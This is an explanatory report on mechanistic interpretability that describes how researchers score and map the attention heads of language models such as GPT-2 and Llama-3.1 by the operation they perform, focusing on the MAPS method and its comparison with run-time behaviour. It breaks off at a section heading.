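# Mapping which attention heads in a language model carry out a given operation

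## What an attention head computes and what a map of heads records

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Each head moves information from some words of a text to others, often changing it on the way. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, from 2024, has 5,120. Mapping heads means choosing one operation, such as turning a country's name into the name of its capital, and checking every head in a model to find those that can carry it out.

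Mapping attention heads is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations into steps a person can follow. Much of the field's vocabulary for attention heads comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and Llama-3.1's about 130,000. For any text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. If the logits of two tokens differ by 1, the token with the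 higher logit is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

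The model keeps one vector for each position in the text, which in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each vector starts as the row for the token at its position. GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position without using any other position. Every head and every MLP computes a new vector from the current one and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token, turns the total into logits.

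Since every component only adds, the last vector at a position is a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

Multiplication by the unembedding matrix is linear, so the logits split into the same terms. A researcher can therefore compute how much one head, by itself, adds to the score for "Mary". (A normalisation step just before the unembedding rescales the sum, and the separate terms need the same rescaling.)

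Elhage and colleagues explain the purpose of attention heads by considering a transformer with no layers. This model embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In the sentence about the store, the residual stream at the last word, "to", initially contains no information about Mary. An attention head has to move her name there, because MLPs process each position separately.

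### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head's work has two parts. It sets a weight on each position up to and including its own, and it converts what it takes from those positions into a vector to add to the residual stream. Let X be the residual stream with one row per position, d the length of a row and H the number of heads in the layer. The QK matrix (for "query-key") produces the weights:

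A = softmax(X · W_QK · Xᵀ / √(d/H))

Before the softmax, the entry in row i and column j is a score for how strongly position i should draw on position j. The softmax makes each row add up to 1. In the field's jargon, position i "attends" to the positions where its row of A has large values, and A as a whole is the attention pattern. The OV matrix (for "output-value") then produces the output:

Y = A · X · W_OV

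The product A · X takes weighted averages of the position vectors, using the weights in A, and W_OV maps these averages to the head's output. Both formulas omit the biases (constant terms) that many models add. Elhelo and Geva (2024) write the OV matrix as W_VO in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*.

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) plays a large part in completing the sentence about the store. Wang and colleagues found that it and two other heads, 9.6 and 10.0, directly raise the score of the right name. At the final "to", these heads place on average 0.59 of their attention on that name. To see what the heads write, the researchers took the residual stream at a name early in the model, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens.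 For each of the three heads, it was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The QK matrix therefore directs head 9.9's attention to "Mary", and the OV matrix uses the information there to raise that name's score.

Head 9.9 attends more to "Mary" than to "John" because its QK matrix responds to a signal from other heads. By layer 9, those heads have added information to the residual stream at "to" that John's name has occurred twice. If Mary had given the drink to John, the same head with the same weights would have attended to "John" and written "John".

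Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable. Once a head attends to a token by a given amount, its effect on the output depends only on that token, not on which position attends to it. They illustrate this with a defect they often saw in one-layer models. A head that attends to "keep" may raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". It must then also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in", because its OV matrix works only on "keep" and has no access to "in".

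Researchers can search for heads by operation because the OV matrix is fixed when training ends. They can compute what a head would write if it attended to "France" without running the model on a text. Whether the head ever attends to "France" at a useful moment depends on the QK matrix and on everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, note that most large models now use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights while each keeps its own query and output weights. The QK and OV matrices of these heads are therefore related. Some models, including Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M1, also replace full attention in some layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The formula for A does not describe the linear-attention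 layers.

### Operations, circuits and ablation

An operation is a function from what a head reads to what it writes. In the simplest operation, copying, the head reads "Mary" and raises the score of "Mary". Another operation maps countries to capitals, so the head reads "France" and raises the score of "Paris". Elhelo and Geva's MAPS is the most systematic search for operations in the weights of heads. They represent an operation as a list of pairs of source and target tokens, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), and call the list a relation. Suppression heads lower the score of the target instead of raising it. One head can carry out several operations, since its OV matrix produces some output for every token in the vocabulary.

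Before anyone made such maps, researchers mostly found heads by studying circuits. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they remove everything outside it and measure how well the circuit performs the task alone.

Removing a component is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and removing that constant does damage unrelated to the task. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their trials. They prefer mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes the information that varies across the set and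 keeps what is constant.

The choice of reference set matters a lot. For the sentence about the store, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a given place, but not which name. If they had averaged over the original sentences, it would also have kept the fact that one of the names occurs twice, which the model needs to answer correctly. Elhelo and Geva use zero ablation, and only at the last position of the prompt, so two papers that both report "removing" a head may have done different things to the model.

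### Why circuits do not add up to a map

In a circuit study, researchers look for the heads a model uses for a given task, while a map records all the heads in the model that can carry out a given operation. Combining circuits does not produce a map, however many there are and even if each one is correct.

The heads in a circuit carry out different operations. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for sentences of the Mary and John type has 26 heads, many of which don't copy names. Some detect that a name has occurred before, and others steer the attention of the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. Anyone looking for the name-copying heads has to separate them from the rest of the circuit.

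More seriously, a circuit leaves out heads that have the ability but do not use it on the task. For example, Elhelo and Geva found from the weights of head 8.11 in GPT-2 small that it can copy 88% of the names they tried. When they ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head's output favoured that name only 23% of the time. It did so 92% of the time when the prompt was a list of names, each repeated after an arrow. Researchers using only the first kind of prompt would have had little reason to notice head 8.11, and Wang and colleagues' circuit does not include it among the name copiers.

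Redundant heads are easy to miss. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for a task and either is enough. A researcher who finds only one can show that it performs as well as the full model, but will have missed the other. Wang and colleagues use this example to distinguish faithfulness (the circuit performs like the model) from completeness (the two still perform alike after the same components are removed from both). They also found redundancy in a real model. When they removed all three of their main name-copying heads at once, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name instead.

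The best evidence that a general map of heads is plausible comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They worried that if a model handled every task in its own way, finding a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the full model. They compared the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium with one that looks quite different, in which the model must name the colour of one of three coloured objects listed in the prompt. Counting the top 2% of heads by importance, they found that the two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The heads that copy a name in one task largely copy a colour in the other.

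Of the seven heads that differ, four belong only to the name task. Three of these are inhibition heads, which steer the copying heads' attention away from certain positions, and the fourth lowers the score of the wrong name. The other three heads belong only to the colour task and pass on which object the question is about. In the colour task, the inhibition heads still attend to the colour words and send out their signal, but they spread it over right and wrong answers alike, so disrupting them slightly improves the result. They are left out of the circuit because they don't help, although they are still doing something close to their usual work. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the model treat colours as it treats names, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, which shows that the model already had an ability that the colour task's circuit did not reveal.

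Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this way. Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit other researchers found in GPT-2 small for a "greater than" task shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in that model.

A map shows which heads could copy a name, but not which of them the model relies on in a given sentence or how they pass information to one another. It also leaves out the MLPs, which matter in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that the model could not complete the sentence about the store once they removed every MLP after the first.

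### What a map consists of

To build a map, a researcher scores each head by how strongly it carries out the operation. The score can be based on four kinds of evidence. The first is the head's weights, which can be analyzed without any text. The second is the attention pattern, which shows where the head attends when the model runs. The third is what the head writes during a run, usually its contribution to the logit of the expected token. The fourth is the effect of an intervention, in which the researcher removes the head, or swaps in its output from a different text, and measures how the model's answer changes.

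Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found the analysis of weights much more complicated in large models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and raises that token's score. Tan and colleagues instead measured how much each head added to the logit of the correct answer on a task that requires finding an item in a long text. In any one layer, a few heads contributed a good deal and many contributed almost nothing, which is a fair argument for mapping by head rather than by layer.

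The finished map is a table with one score for every head in the model. Researchers choose a threshold and list the heads that reach it as carrying out the operation. Elhelo and Geva set theirs at 15% after trying other values and comparing real heads with random matrices. A head counts as carrying out country to capital if, for at least 15% of the countries, its weights place the capital among the highest-scoring tokens, so a head can make the list while failing on most countries. Scores also vary widely between operations. In GPT-2 xl, a larger model of the same family, the best head for capitals scores 0.98, but the best head for homophones, such as "sea" and "see", scores 0.02, so the list for homophones is empty at the 15% threshold.

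## Scoring heads from their weights

The numbers in a head's OV matrix, which is 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, mean little by themselves. To find out whether the matrix turns "France" into "Paris", a researcher has to express its inputs and outputs as tokens. MAPS ("Mapping Attention heads ParameterS"), which Elhelo and Geva published in the ACL proceedings in July 2025, is a general method for doing this.

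### From a weight matrix to a table of tokens

MAPS multiplies three matrices that the model already contains: the embedding matrix E, the head's OV matrix W_VO and the unembedding matrix U. Their product is

M = E · W_VO · U

M has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" is how much the head would raise the logit of "Paris" if it gave all its attention to "France" and that position held just the unmodified token embedding. The row for "France" shows everything the head promotes or demotes when it attends to that word. The column for "Paris" shows which source tokens lead the head to promote "Paris". If a head copies names, the name-by-name part of M has its largest values on the diagonal. Translating weights or vectors into scores over tokens in this way is called vocabulary projection.

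The full table M has about 2.5 billion entries per head with GPT-2's vocabulary and about 17 billion with Llama-3.1's, but testing one operation requires only a small fraction of its rows. To look for heads in GPT-2 xl that map countries to capitals, a researcher stacks the embeddings of 43 countries into a matrix and multiplies it by W_VO and then by U. The result has 43 rows of about 50,000 scores, or 2.2 million numbers, less than a thousandth of M. All the columns are necessary because the score for "Paris" is meaningful only in comparison with the scores for every other token. Elhelo and Geva ran their experiments on a single GPU, except those on Llama-3.1 70B, for which they used machines with eight GPUs.

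### From pairs of tokens to a score

The next step is to write the operation as a relation, or list of token pairs. For each pair, MAPS sorts the source token's row of M from highest to lowest and checks whether the target is among the first k tokens. The share of pairs for which it is there is the static relation score:

static relation score = (pairs whose target is among the k highest entries in the source's row) / (all pairs in the relation)

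An invented example makes the calculation easier to follow. Suppose a tiny model had only six possible target tokens, and one of its heads had these entries in M:

| Source token | Paris | Cairo | Tokyo | Santiago | river | cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Egypt | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
| Japan | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
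| Chile | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −2.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With k = 2, "France" is a hit because "Paris" has the highest score in its row. "Egypt" is also a hit because "Cairo" comes second, after "river". "Japan" is a miss because "Tokyo" comes third, and "Chile" is a miss because "Santiago" comes last. The static relation score is therefore 2 out of 4, or 50%. With k = 1, only "France" would count, and the score would fall to 25%. The score depends only on the order of the numbers within each row, not on their size, so a head with a weak output can score as high as one with a strong output.

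To find suppression heads, MAPS reverses the sign of every entry in the row and repeats the procedure. The highest values now belong to the tokens that the head suppresses most. In the row for "Chile", these are "Santiago" and "Cairo", so the head suppresses the right capital for one country in four and its suppression score is 25%. A real head can likewise promote the targets of some pairs and suppress those of others. A head unrelated to capitals should have promotion and suppression scores close to zero, because the capitals will rank somewhere in the middle of each row.

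The last step is to apply a threshold of 15%. GPT-2 xl has 43 country-capital pairs, and 15% of 43 is 6.45, so a head must have at least seven hits to pass. Random targets would rarely produce that many because the vocabulary is large. With k = 10 and about 50,000 tokens, a target chosen at random would be in the top ten about once in 5,000 tries. If the 43 rows were independent, the expected number of hits per head would be 0.009, and the chance of seven or more would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. But token vectors are not random and independent, so this calculation understates how often a head would pass by chance.

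### Twenty relations and their settings

Elhelo and Geva compiled lists of pairs for 20 relations. They took them from Wikidata, from a list of frequent English words and from datasets in earlier research, and added examples generated by ChatGPT, which they checked by hand. The table shows the number of pairs available for each family of models.

| Relation | Example | Llama-3.1 | Pythia | GPT-2 and Phi-2 |
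|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | ottawa, ottawa | 450 | 432 | 436 |
| Name copying | Walt, Walt | 134 | 113 | 132 |
| Word to first letter | bend, b | 238 | 237 | 238 |
| Word to last letter | bend, d | 238 | 237 | 238 |
| Year to following year | 1728, 1729 | none | 147 | 133 |
| Country to capital | Chile, Santiago | 45 | 32 | 43 |
| Country to language | Denmark, Danish | 51 | 37 | 48 |
| Object to superclass | tiger, animal | 62 | 46 | 65 |
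| Product to company | Xbox, Microsoft | 39 | none | 40 |
| Work to location | chef, kitchen | 48 | 34 | 45 |
| Adjective to comparative | big, bigger | 47 | 44 | 48 |
| Adjective to superlative | angry, angriest | 39 | none | 41 |
| Noun to pronoun | Anna, she | 257 | 238 | 253 |
| Verb to past tense | eat, ate | 110 | 112 | 112 |
| Word to antonym | love, hate | 91 | 88 | 92 |
| Word to compound | hot, hotdog | 38 | none | 36 |
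| Word to homophone | steal, steel | 103 | 88 | 91 |
| Word to synonym | vague, obscure | 154 | 142 | 154 |
| English to French | cat, chat | 32 | none | none |
| English to Spanish | cat, gato | 34 | none | none |

The counts differ because each family cuts text into tokens differently, and M has rows and columns only for single tokens. Elhelo and Geva therefore kept a pair only if both words were single tokens. They also put a space before every word. Tokenizers usually store a common word together with the space in front of it, so " Ralph" may be one token while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". They dropped a relation for any model whose tokenizer left it with 30 pairs or fewer.

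Scores for different operations are hard to compare because some lists count only one of several correct answers. A country has one capital, but "vague" has many synonyms, and a head that promotes "unclear" gets no credit when the list pairs "vague" with "obscure". In GPT-2 xl, the best head for synonyms scores 0.21, while the best head for capitals scores 0.98. Part of that gap may come from the lists, so the scores don't show that the model is nearly five times better at capitals.

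Three of the settings need explanation. The first is a change to E. A head in the middle of the model does not receive the plain embedding of "France", because earlier layers have added to it. Most of what they add depends on the surrounding text, but the first MLP works on each position separately. Its effect on any token can therefore be computed without a text, if we ignore what the first attention layer brings in from other positions. Elhelo and Geva pass each embedding through the first MLP, after the layer normalisation that precedes it, and use the result in place of E. They skip this step for heads in the first layer, which come before the MLP, and for all heads in Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without it. They give no further reason for the Llama exception, so it is probably worth trying both versions when applying MAPS to a new model.

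A small k requires the head to rank the target token near the top. Elhelo and Geva use k = 10 for most relations in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2. They use k = 25 for Llama-3.1 because its larger vocabulary has more ways of writing the same thing. GPT-2 has five tokens for "water", which differ in capitalization, spacing and prefixes, while Llama-3.1 has 13, including German, French and Spanish ones. A Llama-3.1 head that promotes tokens for water could therefore fill its top ten with them and still miss the one counted as the target. The larger k hardly changes the odds of a chance hit because the vocabulary is also larger, and 25 out of 130,000 is about one in 5,200.

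For copying and name copying, k is much smaller (1 for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2, and 3 for Llama-3.1) because Elhelo and Geva wanted a stricter measure. When k is 1, the head must rank the token it attends to above all 50,000 others, so a head that ranks another spelling of the same word slightly higher fails.

Elhelo and Geva write that their test on random matrices would also have justified a threshold below 15%, but they chose 15% so that every listed head would encode a substantial part of its relation. The threshold is a convention, and heads just below it do not differ in kind from heads just above it.

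### Random matrices as a baseline

Elhelo and Geva recognised that a low threshold might pick up patterns that the head itself does not produce. M depends on the embeddings E and unembeddings U as well as on W_VO. Because the embeddings of countries resemble one another, as do the unembeddings of capitals, the pattern in M might come mostly from these similarities and little from the head.

To find out, they replaced each OV matrix with a random one of the same shape. They drew its entries from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation matched the average for the trained matrices in that layer. They then applied the same relations and threshold. No random matrix passed for any relation in Phi-2, either Pythia model or either Llama-3.1 model. In GPT-2 xl, five passed, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 trained heads. If trained heads with no real function passed as often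 as random matrices, about five of the 250 would be false positives.

The calculation that assumes independent hits is unreliable, since it predicts that not even one random matrix would pass, and those five did. This is probably because hits come in clumps. Any matrix sends similar inputs to similar outputs, so if it happens to send "France" towards the capitals, it will tend to send "Egypt" and "Chile" there too. The random matrices include this effect, so they are a much better baseline than counting tokens.

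These random matrices still differ from the OV matrices of real heads in rank. In GPT-2 xl, the residual stream has 1,600 numbers at each position, and a head compresses them to 64 before it expands the result again. A trained OV matrix therefore has a rank of at most 64, meaning that everything it writes lies in a space of at most 64 dimensions. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) expresses this by writing the OV matrix as a sum of simple matrices, 64 in this case, that each read along a single direction and write along a single direction. A random 1,600 by 1,600 matrix with the same mean and spread almost always has a rank of 1,600, so it distributes over 1,600 directions what the trained matrix concentrates in 64.

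The bottleneck doesn't change the chance of a hit for any single pair, because a random matrix of either kind sends "France" in a random direction and is equally likely to put "Paris" in the top ten. But it does make hits cluster more, because it increases the accidental alignment between outputs. Through a random bottleneck of 64 dimensions, the outputs for two unrelated words typically have a cosine similarity (a measure of alignment that runs from −1 to 1) of about 0.13, positive or negative, compared with about 0.03 without the bottleneck. Random matrices of low rank would therefore probably pass somewhat more often than the ones that Elhelo and Geva drew. Since none of those passed in five models, the pass rate could be somewhat higher without undermining the conclusion.

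A baseline of the right rank is easy to make. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use one for a different purpose, to find pairs of heads that pass information to each other. They treat each head's weights as a subspace of the residual stream, 64-dimensional in GPT-2 small, and compare the overlap between two heads' subspaces with the overlap between random subspaces. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap by 64 × 64 / 768, or about 5.3 dimensions, on average, so a raw overlap of five would not be evidence that two heads are connected. The equivalent for MAPS would be to keep the strength of each of a head's 64 directions and randomise the directions themselves.

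Even that would leave a bigger gap in the test, because a head can pass without matching countries to their capitals. A head that promotes the same ten capitals whatever it attends to would still get a hit for each of the ten corresponding countries. Ten out of 43 is 23%, comfortably above the threshold. The problem is worse for relations with few possible targets. A head that always promotes "he", "she", "it" and "they" could score close to 100% on noun to pronoun. A random matrix is unlikely to behave like this, but training could easily produce a head that does, since raising the score of all pronouns is useful in many sentences.

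Shuffling the targets would expose heads that promote capitals regardless of the country. If the list paired "France" with "Cairo" and "Egypt" with "Tokyo", these heads would keep their scores, while heads that match countries to capitals would lose nearly all of theirs. Without the shuffle, a high score is still some evidence of matching. A head whose output doesn't depend on its input can get at most 10 of the 43 capitals, so the output of the head that scores 0.98 in GPT-2 xl must depend on the country. Heads with seven to ten hits remain doubtful. Removing the listed heads from a model also harms the relevant task much more than removing random heads, which is evidence for the lists as a whole but not for each head on them.

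### Earlier searches of the weights

Reading a head's function from its weights predates MAPS. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying automatically in small models without MLPs. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens that M maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises the scores of those same tokens, which is roughly what copying means. A random matrix has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones on average, but in a one-layer model with 12 heads, ten had eigenvalues so predominantly positive that Elhage and colleagues counted them as copying heads. Direct inspection of the weights supported this classification.

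Elhage and colleagues describe the test as strong evidence of copying but not proof. All the eigenvalues can be positive while some tokens lower their own score. Suppose that attending to token A changes A's score by −1 and B's by +4, and attending to token B changes A's score by −2 and B's by +5. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 3, both positive, yet the head lowers A's score whenever it attends to A. Eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here −1 + 5 = 4, so the test measures copying on average, and a strong effect for one token can hide an opposite effect for another.

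The test also works only for copying. When a head maps a country to its capital, the output token differs from the input token, so there is no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. One alternative that Elhage and colleagues mention is to count how often a token's own score is the one it raises most, or is among the k scores it raises most. That count is essentially the static relation score for copying. MAPS extends it by letting the target token differ from the source token.

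Dar and colleagues took vocabulary projection beyond models with one or two attention layers. They argued that all the weights of a trained transformer, including those of the MLPs, can be read as relationships between tokens, and tested the idea mainly on GPT-2 medium. They reasoned that if a vector in the residual stream can be read as a set of scores over the vocabulary, then an OV matrix must turn one set of token scores into another. Recovering a vector from its token scores strictly requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but Dar and colleagues use the transpose instead. People can read only the first few tokens of a list of 50,000, and those tokens represent the vector reasonably well with the transpose but badly with an exact inverse. MAPS avoids this problem on the source side, because each row starts from the vector that the model actually uses for that token.

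An experiment by Dar and colleagues gives indirect evidence that the projection captures something real. They took a model trained to classify film reviews and used the vocabulary to translate its weights into those of a second model that had never seen the task. In 30% of attempts, the combined model classified 70% of reviews correctly without any training, and the other attempts did worse. Guessing would give about 50%, so a good deal of information survived the translation in the successful attempts.

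In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) made the first search that resembles a map in this report's sense, covering every head in several models for one operation. The operation is moving one step along an ordered sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "first" to "second". The sequences are numerals from 1 to 200, number words, ordinal words, days, months, abbreviations of days and months, and letters. They compute the same table as MAPS, including the step through the first MLP, which Elhelo and Geva adopted from this and other earlier work.

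They score hits differently, however. For "Monday", Gould and colleagues compare only the seven days of the week and count a success if "Tuesday" has the highest score. They call a head a successor head if it succeeds for more than half of the tokens on the list. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

A head that promotes all the days equally, or always promotes "Friday", does badly on this test, though MAPS could accept it. But "Tuesday" need only beat the other days, so it could rank thousands of places down in the full vocabulary and still count. A chance success is also far more likely, at one in seven for days against one in 5,000 in MAPS. Using both criteria would exclude most of the heads that either one wrongly accepts. Another weakness of the successor score is that numerals make up about two-thirds of the list, so a head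 could pass the halfway mark on numerals alone. To address this, Gould and colleagues also report the best heads' scores for each kind of sequence.

Gould and colleagues also studied how one matrix can increment so many different things, focusing on head 12.0, the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B. The head can do this largely because of the input it gets from the first MLP. The MLP's outputs for "2", "32", "February" and "second" share a component that stands for a position ending in the digit 2, and there are similar components for the other nine digits. Gould and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from the outputs for numerals only, and it gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens of other kinds, such as months and number words. When they took the output for "fifth", subtracted the component for 5 and added the one for 7, the head promoted "eighth", as it would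 for "seventh".

When the new digit was larger than the old one, this kind of editing worked in 89% of cases for the numerals from 20 to 29 and in 53% for the months. It did much worse when the new digit was smaller, because the head favours any later item in a sequence over any earlier one. It did not work for days or letters. Still, the finding is a good reason to include the first MLP in the calculation. The component that the head increments is in the MLP's output, so a projection from plain embeddings could miss or underrate the operation.

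Searching for one operation at a time can miss other jobs that a high-scoring head does, as the same head shows. Gould and colleagues took 128 passages of 512 tokens each from the model's training data and looked for places where the head improved the prediction of the next token. Incrementing accounted for 38% of the improvement, the largest share of any behaviour they identified. The head also helped to complete acronyms, for instance by attending to "Defense" when the right answer was "OSD", which a list of days and numbers would not have suggested. Partly because a head can do several jobs, Elhelo and Geva test each head on all their relations and also developed a procedure for finding operations that no one has listed.

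### Operations that token pairs cannot express

The most obvious limit is that the method's word lists rely on single tokens. The 43 country-capital pairs for GPT-2 cover less than a quarter of the world's countries, mainly because so many countries and capitals take more than one token. A head that promotes the first token of a longer name may be carrying out the relation, but this doesn't count towards its score. In a separate check, Elhelo and Geva ran the models and found that the scores also hold up for source words of several tokens, though the targets in the lists are still single tokens. They expect the method to miss idioms for a similar reason, since no single token carries the meaning of the whole phrase.

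Some operations do not involve particular words. Many heads attend to the previous token or to the start of the text and pass on information about position, which a list of source and target tokens cannot describe. In models slightly larger than those they analysed in detail, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. These heads do copy in a sense, but they need not rank any token first in its own row, so they can fail the strict version of the copying test.

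MAPS also leaves out the QK matrix. An induction head and a name-copying head may have almost the same entries in M, because both raise the score of the token they attend to. They attend to different tokens and so affect the model's output very differently, but the static score classifies both as copying.

Bias terms are a smaller omission. Many models add a constant vector b to the values that a head reads. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, the constant passes through unchanged, and the head's output becomes A · X · W_VO plus a fixed vector that is the same for every text. Projecting this vector onto the vocabulary adds the same set of numbers to every row of M. These numbers cannot help distinguish France from Egypt, but they can move some tokens into the top ten of every row and push others out. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that the missing terms may influence their estimates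 and leave including them to future work.

Dar and colleagues leave out layer normalisation on the grounds that it changes only the length of a vector and not its direction. Length does not affect the static relation score, because multiplying a whole row by the same positive number preserves the order of the tokens. In most models, though, the layer also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can change the order. Wang and colleagues apply the final normalisation before reading off the tokens, and MAPS does not.

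Low scores are hardest to interpret in the early layers. Vocabulary projection multiplies a head's output directly by the unembedding matrix, which assumes that the output already represents a prediction about the next token. That is reasonable near the end of the model, where little computation remains. But heads in early layers often produce output for later heads and MLPs to use. The heads that detect John's repeated name, for example, produce a signal for other heads, and that signal need not favour any word in the vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers compute general-purpose features of this kind, and they propose extending the method with learned linear maps that translate early vectors into the form they would have at the end of the model. Until someone does so, a score of zero in the third layer could mean that the head does not carry out the operation, or that it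 carries out part of it in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode.

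## Whether weight-based scores predict what heads do

MAPS computes what a head would write if it gave all its attention to the source word and if that word's position held little information beyond the word itself. Neither condition holds exactly in a running model. Elhelo and Geva ran three experiments to find out how much this matters. They compared the scores with what heads write during a run, repeated the comparison with names that take several tokens, and removed the highest-scoring heads to see what the model lost.

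### Comparing the scores with the heads' output

For the first experiment, they put each source word into four prompts. For "France", these were "This is a document about France", "The story of France contains", "When I think about France I think about" and "No France means no". They didn't use the word alone because heads often attend heavily to the first token of a text, whatever it is. They multiplied each head's output at the source word's position by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the target was among the k highest-scoring tokens, with the same k as for the static score. The dynamic relation score is the share of pairs for which it was.

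Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, each with a static and a dynamic score for every relation. For each relation, Elhelo and Geva calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if they rose together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they had no linear relationship.

Each comparison had two versions. In the "fixed" version, the head was forced to attend from the source word only to that same word. In the "free" version, the head attended wherever it normally would. The table gives the correlations for nine of the relations.

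| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, fixed | Llama-3.1 8B, free | Pythia 12B, fixed | Pythia 12B, free | GPT-2 xl, fixed | GPT-2 xl, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Word to antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
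| Copying | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Country to language | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 | none | none | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

With fixed attention, the correlation in Llama-3.1 8B is between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations. The other three are the last three in the table. Elhelo and Geva point out that some low correlations occur where no head carries out the relation well. This is consistent with the result for the "work to location" relation, where the best head scores only 0.10. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the best head for homophones scores 0.08 and the correlation there is 0.85.

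The fixed version is a narrow test. When a head attends only to "France", its output is the residual stream at "France" multiplied by the OV matrix. The static calculation uses the same OV matrix, unembedding matrix and k. It differs mainly in starting from the embedding, usually after the first MLP, instead of the vector built up by earlier layers, and in leaving out normalisation and the bias added to the values. A high correlation therefore means that these simplifications have little effect on the score. This result is especially useful for GPT-2 xl, which has such biases and reaches 0.80 or more on 16 of 18 relations. But a head that promotes the same ten capitals in every text would get the same score both ways, so the comparison can't show whether a head matches capitals to countries.

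The free version comes closer to testing what heads do in practice, and the results are weaker. In Llama-3.1 8B most correlations barely change, but word to last letter drops from 0.67 to 0.36 and word to compound from 0.78 to 0.62. Copying in Pythia 6.9B drops from 0.88 to 0.45. Elhelo and Geva conclude that some heads switch operation depending on the context. A simpler explanation may be enough for copying. A head that copies whatever it attends to need not attend to "Walt" from the position of "Walt", and if it attends to an earlier word, it will copy that word instead, which is still the same operation. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small, whose dynamic score for names depends heavily on the prompt, seems to be an example.

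Suppression scores are about as predictive overall, but they fail badly in a few cases. For suppressing names in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation is 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.95 with free attention. For suppressing pronouns in Llama-3.1 70B, it is only 0.33 and 0.30. The lack of a head that does this can't explain the low correlations, because the best head has a static score of 0.46.

### Thousands of heads that score zero

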